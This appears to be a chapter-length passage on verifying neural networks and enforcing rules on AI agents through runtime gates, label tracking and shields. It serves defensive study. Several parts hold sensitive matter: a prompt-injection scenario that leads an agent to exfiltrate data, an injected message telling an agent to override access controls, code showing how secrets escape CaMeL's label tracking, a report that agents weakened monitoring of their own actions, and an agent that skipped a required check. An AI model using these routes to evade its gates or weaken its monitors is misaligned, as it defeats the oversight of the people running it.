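Once the company knows that the network breaks the rule at 0.7, it can leave the weights alone and add a gate that refuses access whenever c is at most 0.7. Or it can change the weights a little and prove that the changed network follows the rule.

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, show how to find the smallest such change within one layer. They start from a list of inputs that the network gets wrong. For each input, the values entering the chosen layer are fixed, so the changes to that layer's weights can serve as the inputs to a new network. An ordinary verifier can then search for changes of at most some size δ that correct the output for every input on the list, and a binary search finds the smallest δ. The verifier then checks the repaired network against the whole rule.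 If it finds another counterexample, that input is added to the list and the process repeats.

In the example, suppose only the two output weights can change, so that y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ − 0.6, and both start at 1. Ruling out the counterexample c = 0.7, s = 1 requires 0.7v₁ ≤ 0.6, so v₁ must fall to 6/7. The verifier then finds the counterexample c = 0.7, s = 0, so v₂ must also fall to 6/7. With both weights at 6/7, y is at most 0 for every clearance up to 0.7, and the proof succeeds.

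The repair can also change decisions that the rule doesn't cover. For an employee with a clearance of 0.8 and a request of strength 0.85, the original network gave y = 0.05 and granted access. The repaired network gives about −0.04 and refuses access, although the rule doesn't concern clearances above 0.7. The gate would not have changed this decision. The smallest change to the weights doesn't necessarily cause the smallest change in behaviour, and Goldberger and colleagues claim only that a small change is less likely to disturb other behaviour.

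The repair is also fragile, because at c = 0.7 and s = 1 the new y is exactly 0. The proof uses exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers and might get a result slightly above 0. Requiring a margin, for example y ≤ −0.001, would be safer.

If a program outside the network can read c, the gate is clearly better. It is short and easier to prove correct than a network, and it keeps the existing evidence about the model valid. Changing the weights makes more sense if the network has to work out the clearance itself, say from a photograph of a badge, or if it runs on a device where nobody can add a gate. The company can then rerun its earlier proofs automatically on the changed network, but it has to repeat its tests.

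### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues report on gives the best picture of what current verifiers can do. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a rule and a time limit. A tool scored 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, zero for no answer, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. If one tool reported a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers ran the network on the counterexample to see whether it was real.

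The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came second with 3,108. The organisers recorded one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. The winner's results on three groups of networks are below.

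| Networks | Size | What the rules require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons each | Safe advice in a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 settled: 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| VGG-16 | 138 million weights | Same label after small changes to an image | 18 of 18 proved |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, about 70,000 weights | Same label after small changes to an image | 123 of 200 proved |

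The VGG-16 result shows that even a large network can be checked if X is small enough. In some of those tasks, only a single pixel changes. The ACAS Xu rules are closer to what a company would want, since they cover whole ranges of situations. When researchers first checked them, some tasks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them with a limit of about two minutes per task.

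Transformers matter most here because nearly all language models are transformers. The two in the competition were tiny and simplified, and they labelled only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 tasks on these transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score here is weak evidence.

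Even networks designed for verification can take too long to verify. *Certified training* trains a network so that bounds on it will be tight. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks. It failed to settle 2,994, about 5 percent overall and 14 percent for one network. The best of the six labelled 85 percent of images correctly, but the verifier could prove the label stable under small changes for only 60 percent.

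A certificate based on such a proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from a new tool called Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A false counterexample does little harm because anyone can run the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to notice. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a rule holds when a search through sampled inputs suggests it does. These results are "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a company should at least run two independently written verifiers on any rule that matters.

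### From a region of numbers to actual sentences

"Every input close to this one" has a clear meaning for images and sensor readings, but not for sentences, because no sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Is there a person I can talk to?". For text, verifiers therefore work on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences so that similar sentences get similar numbers.

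The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses this approach for two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising medical questions that a chatbot could answer harmfully. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) set out the general method in *NLP verification*. They generate variants of a sentence by adding typing errors, changing words or having a language model rephrase it. They then compute the embedding of every variant and draw the smallest box that contains all the embeddings, which here has 30 dimensions. The verifier must prove that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right label at every point in the box.

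The two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence, so some of the 662 failures may never occur in use. A proof covers every variant that went into the box, but a new paraphrase with the same meaning can fall outside it.

A new paraphrase can easily fall outside the box in 30 dimensions. Suppose each of its 30 numbers has a 98 percent chance of falling within the box's range, independently of the others. Then only 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, of new paraphrases land inside. A larger box would contain more of them, but it would also contain more points that the classifier labels differently, and the proof would fail.

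The company could use the same method for a classifier that detects personal data. It might build a box around the embedding of "Our colleague on the third floor is back from surgery on Monday" and prove that the classifier flags every point inside. The proof would cover a paraphrase such as "The man by the lifts had his operation and returns after the weekend" only if its embedding lies in the box. The certificate would therefore have to report the share of new paraphrases that fall inside, as measured by testing. It would also have to name the exact embedding model, because the proof starts from the embeddings that model produces.

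### What has been proved about language models

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound method that only sends prompts to the model may have to try all of them. A proof therefore has to use the model's internal structure or cover a much smaller set of cases.

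Current verifiers can't handle a complete language model, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) acknowledge in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They work on one layer at a time, mostly in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Researchers often interpret such models through simplified stand-ins for individual layers. Ladner and Althoff computed guaranteed limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. To extend this to a whole model, they propose verifying each block of layers separately, then showing that all of one block's possible outputs lie inside the region already verified for the next. This doesn't work yet, because the region they could handle at the sixth layer of GPT-2 was about five times too small.

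Better verifiers would not remove every obstacle, because some of the claims people want to prove are false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses GPT-2. It bounds the behaviour of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, in the first two layers for five sample inputs.

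Another approach is to check a limited set of outputs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a tree of possible continuations of one prompt, up to a fixed length. At each step, the method keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold α or their number reaches a maximum k. The remaining probability goes to end states that the method doesn't examine. A *model checker*, a program that explores every state of the tree, then computes the exact probability of reaching a text with some property, such as biased wording.

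The company could use this to ask how likely the model is to state a salary within ten tokens of a particular question. But with α = 0.9, the tree is only guaranteed to cover 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the probability. If no salary appears in the tree, the probability of disclosure could be as high as 65 percent. With α = 0.999, the uncovered probability is at most about 1 percent, but if that takes 20 tokens at each step, the tree has about ten trillion branches. The result would also apply only to that one question.

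Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the model with a *weighted automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that assigns a number, such as a probability, to every string of tokens. Such machines are easier to analyse, and computer scientists have long had methods for checking and comparing them. Agarwal and colleagues rewrite the attention step of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, and then approximate that network with an automaton. To do this, they tabulate the network's outputs for every combination of beginning and ending up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beginnings of just two tokens would need 2.5 billion rows. For now the method is a theoretical link between the two kinds of model and can't check a real assistant.

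The most complete proof concerns a very small piece of behaviour. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied how a model the size of GPT-2 decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. The verified object is a *circuit*, a small part of the network that performs this task, with three connections. For 1,280 fixed prompts, a solver confirmed that

- the circuit makes the same choice as a simple reference program,
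- irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect the choice,
- each of the three connections is necessary for some prompts, and
- small disturbances of the circuit's final internal state don't change the choice.

The first two results add little to what running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would show. The last needs a proof because it covers infinitely many disturbances. To get these results, Somani had to change the model considerably, using simpler mathematical functions, replacing attention heads with short programs and adjusting some of the remaining weights. Somani writes, "We must build the object we can verify." The proof therefore doesn't apply to the original model. On a similar task with brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

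A "certificate" can rely on a theorem whose assumptions have been tested only on some inputs. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for the blocks of GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B. Each certificate compares a block with a separate implementation of it and contains *hashes*, digital fingerprints of the files involved. A theorem that Andric checked in Lean limits the whole model's error if every block's error has a known limit for all inputs. But Andric measured the block errors only on recorded prompts, and one GPT-2 experiment used just two. Nobody has shown that the theorem's assumption holds for other prompts, so Andric describes the certificates as empirical evidence. They are still useful for showing exactly which files were tested.

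None of this proves that the company's assistant follows any of the five rules. A verifier can help if the company gives part of the work to a small network with numerical inputs, such as the one that decides about confidential files.

### Proofs relative to a model of the world

A proof about f_w would cover only the network's outputs, but the company cares about how those outputs affect its money and data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes including these effects in the proof. The approach has three parts: a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

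The main argument for proving the rule is that a proof, unlike a set of tests, covers every situation the world model allows. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so engineers can examine them one by one. Even a powerful AI that nobody trusts could write the proof, because a simple program can check each step.

Small versions of this already exist. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns a network that controls a *quadrotor*, a drone with four propellers. The rule requires the drone to remain stable, so the verifier needs a model of how the drone moves. The benchmark's designers trained a second small network to approximate this motion, and α,β-CROWN then settled all 80 tasks, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. But the proofs apply only to a drone that moves exactly as the second network predicts. A real drone could still crash if a gust of wind pushed it in a way that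 the network doesn't represent.

The central objection to the proposal is that a correct proof is worth little if the world model or the specification is wrong. Suppose the company proves that its assistant never exceeds the transfer cap, using a world model in which each request leads to one payment. If the bank's software repeats a request after a lost connection and pays twice, the recipient can get 8,000 dollars from a 4,000-dollar transfer. Similarly, every step of a proof about the mistranslated cap would be valid, even though that cap limited each transfer instead of the daily total. AI systems that write better proofs don't solve this problem, because neither mistake is in the proof.

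A defender can reply that people can find and correct mistakes in an explicit model, whereas a test suite leaves many of its assumptions unstated. The company could also make its model more cautious, for example by allowing the bank to carry out any request up to twice. The proof would then fail until engineers gave each payment a unique number that the bank accepts only once. This reply is good when people can list the ways things go wrong, but less convincing when they can't. If the model were cautious enough to allow almost any behavior, very little could be proved.

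The proposal's value depends on whether a model of the relevant part of the world can be both accurate and small enough to analyse. This seems realistic for payments, since banks already define what a transfer does and keep a ledger of the results, but most of the proof would be about the ledger and the software that sends the money, with very little about the network. It doesn't seem realistic for the personal-data rule, because a model of the world would have to predict what each reader could infer from a sentence about a colleague's surgery, given everything that reader already knows.

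## Enforcing a new rule outside the model

With a runtime gate, the company can enforce its transfer cap and its withdrawal rule without proving anything about the network. The model proposes each action, and the gate allows or blocks it. When management adopts a new rule, an engineer updates the gate without changing the weights.

### What the guarantee depends on

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called FORGE, whose design does not depend on how a model reaches its decisions. The company can therefore switch the assistant to a newer model and keep its evidence about the gate.

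The guarantee has three conditions:

- Every action passes through the gate.
- The facts that the gate reads are true.
- The model cannot alter the gate.

To meet the first condition, the company can give the bank password to the gate and keep it from the assistant. The bank will then reject any request that bypasses the gate.

The second condition is why the running total comes from the bank's ledger. Facts about a user can come from a login token, which the model can't change. AWS gives the example of a discount for a shop's best customers.

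The third condition matters in practice, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own actions. An assistant with permission to edit any file on a server can also edit the gate's rules if they are stored there. Palumbo and colleagues therefore exclude from their guarantee any policy that lets an agent change the policy or the running gate.

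### Checking one request at a time

The simplest gates check each request on its own. AWS's AgentCore Gateway, which sits between an agent and its tools, does this with Cedar rules. It blocks every request by default, and each permit rule adds an exception. If someone connects a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool and a user complains. If the gateway allowed requests by default, the same mistake might cause a leak.

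The gateway can also hide tools. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policy would block in every case.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared hiding tools from a model with telling the model not to use them. It used 507 tool descriptions and 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one task, a message claiming to come from the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent refund. Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools at once. In one version of the test, the prompt also listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. In another, a gate removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table shows how often the models chose a forbidden tool.

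| Model | No restriction | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the models had to choose from a list that contained no forbidden tools. In real use a model might still guess the name of a hidden tool, so Uppala's gate checks permission again when the call arrives.

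The other figures probably overstate the danger. The test forced the models to call some tool, even when refusing would have been the right response. In a separate test, Uppala gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil and allowed them to call no tool. With the list in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99 cases, but Llama did so in only 13. All three are small models from 2024 and 2025. Current frontier models may follow such a list more reliably, but the gate's result would be the same with any of them.

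Removing tools had mixed effects on ordinary work. On 140 permitted requests, the success rate rose from 74 to 82 percent for Llama and from 16 to 19 percent for Haiku, but fell from 59 to 49 percent for Qwen. The gate never blocked a permitted call, so the differences came from how each model chose from a shorter list of tools.

In a gate of this kind, proofs cover only the rules. Solver analysis of Cedar policies can prove, for example, that no rule permits a transfer above some amount. The company still has to trust the gateway and the rule evaluator, as well as the facts in each request.

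Hiding tools is also too coarse for the transfer cap. The assistant needs the transfer tool, and whether a transfer is allowed depends on how much the assistant has already paid.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Cedar stores nothing between requests, so another program has to record how much each recipient has received today and whether the assistant still has the user's permission. The gate needs this information to enforce the transfer cap and the withdrawal rule.

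In the following trace, all five actions happen on the same day, and the user withdraws access between the fourth and the fifth.

| Proposed action | Already paid to A | Access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay supplier A 3,000 dollars | 0 | Active | Allow |
| 2. Pay supplier A 1,800 dollars | 3,000 | Active | Allow |
| 3. Pay supplier A 500 dollars | 4,800 | Active | Block, because the total would be 5,300 |
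| 4. Pay supplier A 200 dollars | 4,800 | Active | Allow, because the total is exactly 5,000 |
| 5. Email supplier A a receipt | 5,000 | Withdrawn | Block |

The third action leaves the total unchanged because no money moved. The text of the last email doesn't show that it breaks a rule, and the gate would have allowed the same email a few minutes earlier.

Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, lets engineers write such rules directly. According to InfoQ, a rule can depend on whether something happened within a given period, how many times, with how many different values, and the total of the amounts. Before Cedar evaluates a request, an interpreter computes the result from the recorded history and adds it to the request as an ordinary field.

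Enforcing the transfer cap requires the sum. But Dogwood measures periods back from the present, such as the last 24 hours, and AWS has planned but not yet released limits that reset at midnight. Whether Dogwood can express the rule therefore depends on what the company means by "a day". The withdrawal rule depends only on whether a withdrawal has happened. Dogwood's history contains only tool requests and their results, so the user's withdrawal has to appear there in some form. It may be easier to have the gate read the current access status from the login system, in which case plain Cedar is enough.

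Parallel requests can defeat a rule that looks correct. In AWS's example, an agent with a 5,000-dollar cap requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero each time and it allows all three. If it adds up requests, it blocks the third. But a rule that counted every request, including blocked ones, would also refuse the fourth action in the trace above, because it would include 500 dollars that were never paid. A better gate would reserve the amount when it allows a transfer and release it only after the bank confirms that the transfer failed.

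Dogwood also has a serious drawback for anyone who wants a certificate. Cedar's solver analysis doesn't work on rules about history, so the company can no longer prove that a new version of the cap permits nothing the old one blocked. It also has to trust the event log, including its timestamps, the origin of each event and the separation between customers. The company could instead keep the Cedar rule with its `paidToday` field and have the bank's ledger supply the total. The solver could then analyse the rule, but not the program that adds up the payments.

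#### Using a solver during the run

A solver can still check rules about history while the assistant is running, because by then the history is a finite list of known events. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a gate on this idea. When an agent proposes an action, VIGIL turns the actions so far and the proposed one into a set of logical facts T, and the rule into a formula R. If

T ∧ R

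is unsatisfiable, the action would contradict the rule and VIGIL blocks it. (UNSAT is bad news here, whereas in the comparison of two policy versions it meant that the new one permitted nothing extra.) For the last email in the trace, T would contain the withdrawal followed by the email, and R would require that no message follow a withdrawal. The solver also returns the facts that conflict, so the company can tell the user why the gate blocked the email.

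VIGIL can follow a particular file or value from one step to the next. Li and colleagues describe an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving system. A rule required it to check any estimate of the camera's motion before using it. The agent marked moving objects using an estimate it had produced but not checked, and then checked only the format of the final result. Each call was acceptable on its own and the result passed the format check, even though the agent had broken the rule.

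On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8 percent of the violations, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct. The solver correctly answers the formulas it receives, so the errors probably arise earlier, when VIGIL translates rules from plain language or infers what each tool call did. Li and colleagues trust the solver and the program that records the calls, and they assume this record is complete. But if an agent runs a script, the record shows only that the script ran, not what it did.

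#### Watching what a program actually does

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that type commands into a terminal. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back the command's network traffic. It also records the command's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact another computer. If the effects comply with the policy, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

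Tether gives each file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and updates the labels as data move. In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copy made the report sensitive. If a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats B as possibly containing data from A, as a precaution.

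Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and proved several properties of it. For example, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a blocked action leaves the gate's labels unchanged. Policy authors can also prove their own requirements, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file. The gate runs the same Lean definitions that the proofs cover, whereas Cedar's developers test whether a separate program agrees with the formal version. Tether's proofs start from actions such as "copy" and "upload", so the company still has to trust the operating system, the recording of system calls and the step that translates those calls into actions.

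The evaluation used two collections of programming tasks, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 ordinary runs in total. Among the runs that Tether could fully trace, it blocked every attack and wrongly stopped 2.3 percent of ordinary runs in one collection and 5.0 percent in the other. The 100 percent block rate excludes attacks that work through databases or background programs, whose activity Tether can't follow in detail, and attacks that break no rule about files or networks.

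#### Changing a limit that actions use up

A limit that depends on past actions is harder to amend than a fixed permission. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The gate searches its permissions in order. The first covers B and the second covers A, so the agent can delete A and then B. If an engineer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can't then delete B, because only the permission for A is left. The wider policy blocks a legitimate task, and it also lets the agent delete A twice, which the old policy forbade.

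Agenra checks a revision by trying to match every permission that an action uses under the old rules with one it could use under the new rules. If such a matching exists and stays valid after each step, any sequence of actions that the old policy allowed remains possible. Lean checks the argument. Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 revisions they had written themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that didn't.

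This certificate covers usefulness but not safety. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the limit on sending a confidential report's public summary, every old workflow still worked, but the agent could now send the summary twice. The proof assumes that actions arrive one at a time, which is false in AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers. The company would also have to trust the Python code that connects the verified part to the tools.

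### Following data from its source to its recipient

The personal-data rule depends on what an email contains, and reading the text requires judgment. A gate can avoid some of this judgment by tracking where data came from. The company might label everything from its personnel database "personal". Any value the assistant computes from labelled data gets the same label, and the gate blocks labelled emails to recipients not on the approved list.

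FORGE shows how this works when someone attacks an agent. A user asks the agent to summarise a supplier's document, which contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send an email. FORGE records which events may have influenced which others, then applies two rules.

1. If an event depends on another event that has the label "untrusted" or "secret", it gets that label too.
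2. If an email to an outsider has both labels, block it.

The email depends on the supplier's document and on the confidential file, so it has both labels and FORGE blocks it. An email based only on the supplier's document would go through. The rule language, Datalog, always produces exactly one verdict from a finite set of facts. But Palumbo and colleagues assume that the software that intercepts actions and records dependencies works correctly. If it misses a dependency, the email doesn't get the label it should have.

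Labels tend to spread too far. If one model reads a personnel file, everything it writes afterwards may depend on that file, even a message about lunch. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains how CaMeL, a system published in 2025, limits this spread by using two models. One model plans the task and requests actions but never reads untrusted data. The other reads the untrusted data and returns values but can't request actions. The planning model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking the label of every value.

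#### How a secret can escape its label

Garby and colleagues, who built a competing system, found two ways for secrets to get past CaMeL's tracking. The first uses an old trick, which looks roughly like this:

```
rich = True
flag = True
if balance > 100000: flag = False
if flag: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich!")
```

Suppose the balance is secret and above 100,000 dollars. The third line changes `flag`, which becomes secret because the change depended on the balance. The interpreter then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `rich` remains true and keeps its public label. With a smaller balance, `rich` becomes false and is still public. Its value therefore reveals whether the balance exceeds 100,000 dollars, but the gate allows the email because the label is public. The interpreter misses this leak because it tracks only the assignments it carries out, and the leak depends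 on one it skips.

The second leak is in the Python loop that reruns a program after a failure. CaMeL does not track this loop, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. An attacker who can repeat the attempt learns one yes-or-no fact each time, so seventeen attempts are enough to find a balance below $131,072 (2¹⁷) to the nearest dollar.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. They proved in Lean that every program in it has a property called *noninterference*, which means that secret inputs don't affect public outputs. Since language models are random, the theorem concerns probabilities. For any two secrets s and s′, any public input p and any public output o,

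Pr(o | p, s) = Pr(o | p, s′).

Under the theorem, someone who sees only the public outputs learns nothing about the secret, however often they repeat the experiment. The one exception is what they could learn from whether a program finishes, which the theorem doesn't cover. The same argument shows that untrusted inputs can't influence trusted outputs.

A programmer can start a separate conversation with the model for untrusted data, so the labels don't have to spread to everything else. When a task needs an exception, the programmer marks it with a command that a reviewer can find. Marking data as trusted doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. The proofs cover the actual program that calls the model, but the company still has to choose the right labels, exceptions and tool checks.

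#### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with hidden malicious instructions. With its enforcement on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. When they turned CaMeL's checks on, it completed half as many. The LLMbda agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The two failures don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that data flow only as the labels and exceptions permit, because the labels and exceptions may still permit harmful flows.

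The comparison covers only one set of tasks, and one of the competing teams ran it, so the exact drop in completed tasks could be quite different for the company's assistant. Palumbo and colleagues also report that the drop depends on the design. On AgentDojo, FORGE let attacks through about as rarely as label-based systems did, and the agent completed substantially more tasks.

Labels would enforce only part of the company's personal-data rule. An email that quotes the personnel database gets the label automatically. But if a manager types "Our colleague on the third floor is back from surgery on Monday" into the chat, the sentence gets no label, because it doesn't come from a source that the company has labelled as personal. The number of employees in an office would get the label because it comes from the personnel database, although it reveals nothing about any one person. The company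 could make an exception for such totals, but someone would have to check that they never cover an office with one employee.

### Shields for machines that cannot simply stop

The assistant can always do nothing, which never breaks the transfer cap. A moving machine doesn't have this option, because by the time it is about to break a rule, it may be too late to prevent the violation. For such machines, engineers can compute a *shield*, a gate that blocks any action after which the machine might be unable to keep the rule. Computing the shield requires the rule and a model of how the machine and its surroundings behave, but not the weights of the network that controls the machine.

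Suppose a trained network drives a delivery cart in a warehouse. At each step, it can raise or lower the cart's speed by one or keep it the same, up to a maximum speed of 3. The cart then moves a number of metres equal to its speed. After training, the company adopts a rule that the cart must never enter the loading bay. A state consists of the cart's speed and its distance from the bay.

The computation starts with W₀, the set of all states in which the cart is outside the bay. It then repeatedly removes states from which no action is safe:

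Wₙ₊₁ = {s in Wₙ : some action leads from s only to states in Wₙ}.

The word "only" matters if an action can have several results, for example because the floor is sometimes wet, but in this simple model each action has one result. The first round removes speed 3 at distances of 0 and 1 metre, because the cart would enter the bay even after braking to 2. It also removes speed 2 at 0 metres. The second round removes speed 3 at 2 metres, because braking leads to speed 2 at 0 metres, which the first round removed. The third round removes nothing, so the computation ends. The cart needs at least 1 metre at speed 2 and at least 3 metres at speed 3.

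Suppose the cart is 5 metres from the bay at speed 2, and the network's chosen action would accelerate it to 3. The cart would then be 2 metres from the bay, which doesn't yet break the rule, so a gate that checked only the next state would allow the action. But a cart at speed 3 needs 3 metres to stop, so it would enter the bay however hard it braked. The shield blocks the acceleration but lets the cart stay at speed 2.

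If management later requires the cart to stay at least 2 metres from the bay, the network and the model remain the same, but engineers have to recompute the safe set. The required distance at speed 3 rises from 3 to 5 metres. Because the new rule is stricter, they can start from the old safe set and only remove states. If the rule became looser, some removed states might be safe again, so they would have to start over. If the company buys heavier carts that take longer to brake, it needs a new model and a new shield even though the rule hasn't changed.

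A cart that is 4 metres away at speed 3 when the rule changes is safe under the old rule but can't avoid breaking the new one. The company should therefore switch shields only when every cart is in a state that the new shield classifies as safe, for example overnight when they are all parked far from the bay.

The computation considers every state in the model, so it proves that the cart never breaks the rule within the model, but the company still has to trust the model and the cart's sensors. The number of states also limits the method. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, so shields suit systems that engineers can describe with a few variables.

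### Gates in commercial use

Commercial systems use simpler methods than most of those above. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers and 21 production systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, as of April 2026.

| Method | Papers that study it | Systems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on folders, networks or tools | 4 | 16 |
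| Asking the user to approve actions | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 8 | 0 |
| Comparing actions with the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

The fourteen systems with written policies do not all enforce them outside the model. Production systems mostly accept policies in ordinary language and rely on the model that proposes the actions to read and follow them. Requiring a person's approval does provide outside enforcement, but a single programming task can produce dozens of requests, and people soon stop reading them. Folder and network limits can be enforced without a model or a person, but users tend to widen them and rarely narrow them again.

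AWS previewed a more ambitious service, Greenlight, in December 2026. It blocks all tools and network destinations until a team approves them. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that automated reasoning then looks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. The approved rules run outside the agent's control, in AgentCore Gateway or in a sandbox called Strands Box.

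Greenlight improves on AWS's earlier service mainly by examining sequences of tool calls before deployment. The analyst Frank Dickson explains in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that a solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools and searches for one that breaks a rule. It can also find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For the company, one such pair would be permission to read the personnel database and permission to email outsiders.

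The AWS press release *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent* says that agents will always stay within the set boundaries. AWS's documentation qualifies this claim, according to Dickson. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions truthfully, so it wouldn't notice an identity check that wrongly returned "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. Some checks end without an answer. The check of an agent's permissions covers only the gateway that the customer names and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different one. The claim therefore depends on the same conditions as any other gate, and the customer has to make sure that they hold.

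*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used to justify the service. An agent that makes an error in 0.1 percent of its steps has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. (If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.) But a gate can stop only errors that break a rule. If the assistant pays 400 dollars to the wrong supplier, the gate allows the payment because it is well below the cap.

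## Rules that no runtime gate can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced by any runtime gate, even one that intercepts every action and receives only accurate information. A gate's decision must come before an action takes effect, and it can depend only on what has happened so far in the current run. A gate therefore can't enforce a rule when compliance depends on what happens later, or on what the assistant would have done in other circumstances. The company's calendar rule is of the second kind.

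### What one run can show

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which watches a single run, and stops it when the next step would break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. The proof starts from what such a monitor knows:

- It has no access to other possible runs, so each run must keep or break the rule on its own.
- It doesn't know the future, so it must stop a run that would break the rule now, even if a later step might have put things right.
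- It must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Access rules qualify, because they are broken as soon as someone attempts a forbidden operation. The rule "Nobody waits forever for a shared printer" doesn't qualify, because however long someone has waited, the printer could become free at the next step. Rules about what an observer can infer from a system's behaviour don't qualify either, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been with a different secret.

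A runtime monitor can't enforce every safety property. It must be able to compute whether a history is permitted, a condition that later work such as Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* added, and to prevent the step that completes the violation. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because no monitor can stop time from passing.

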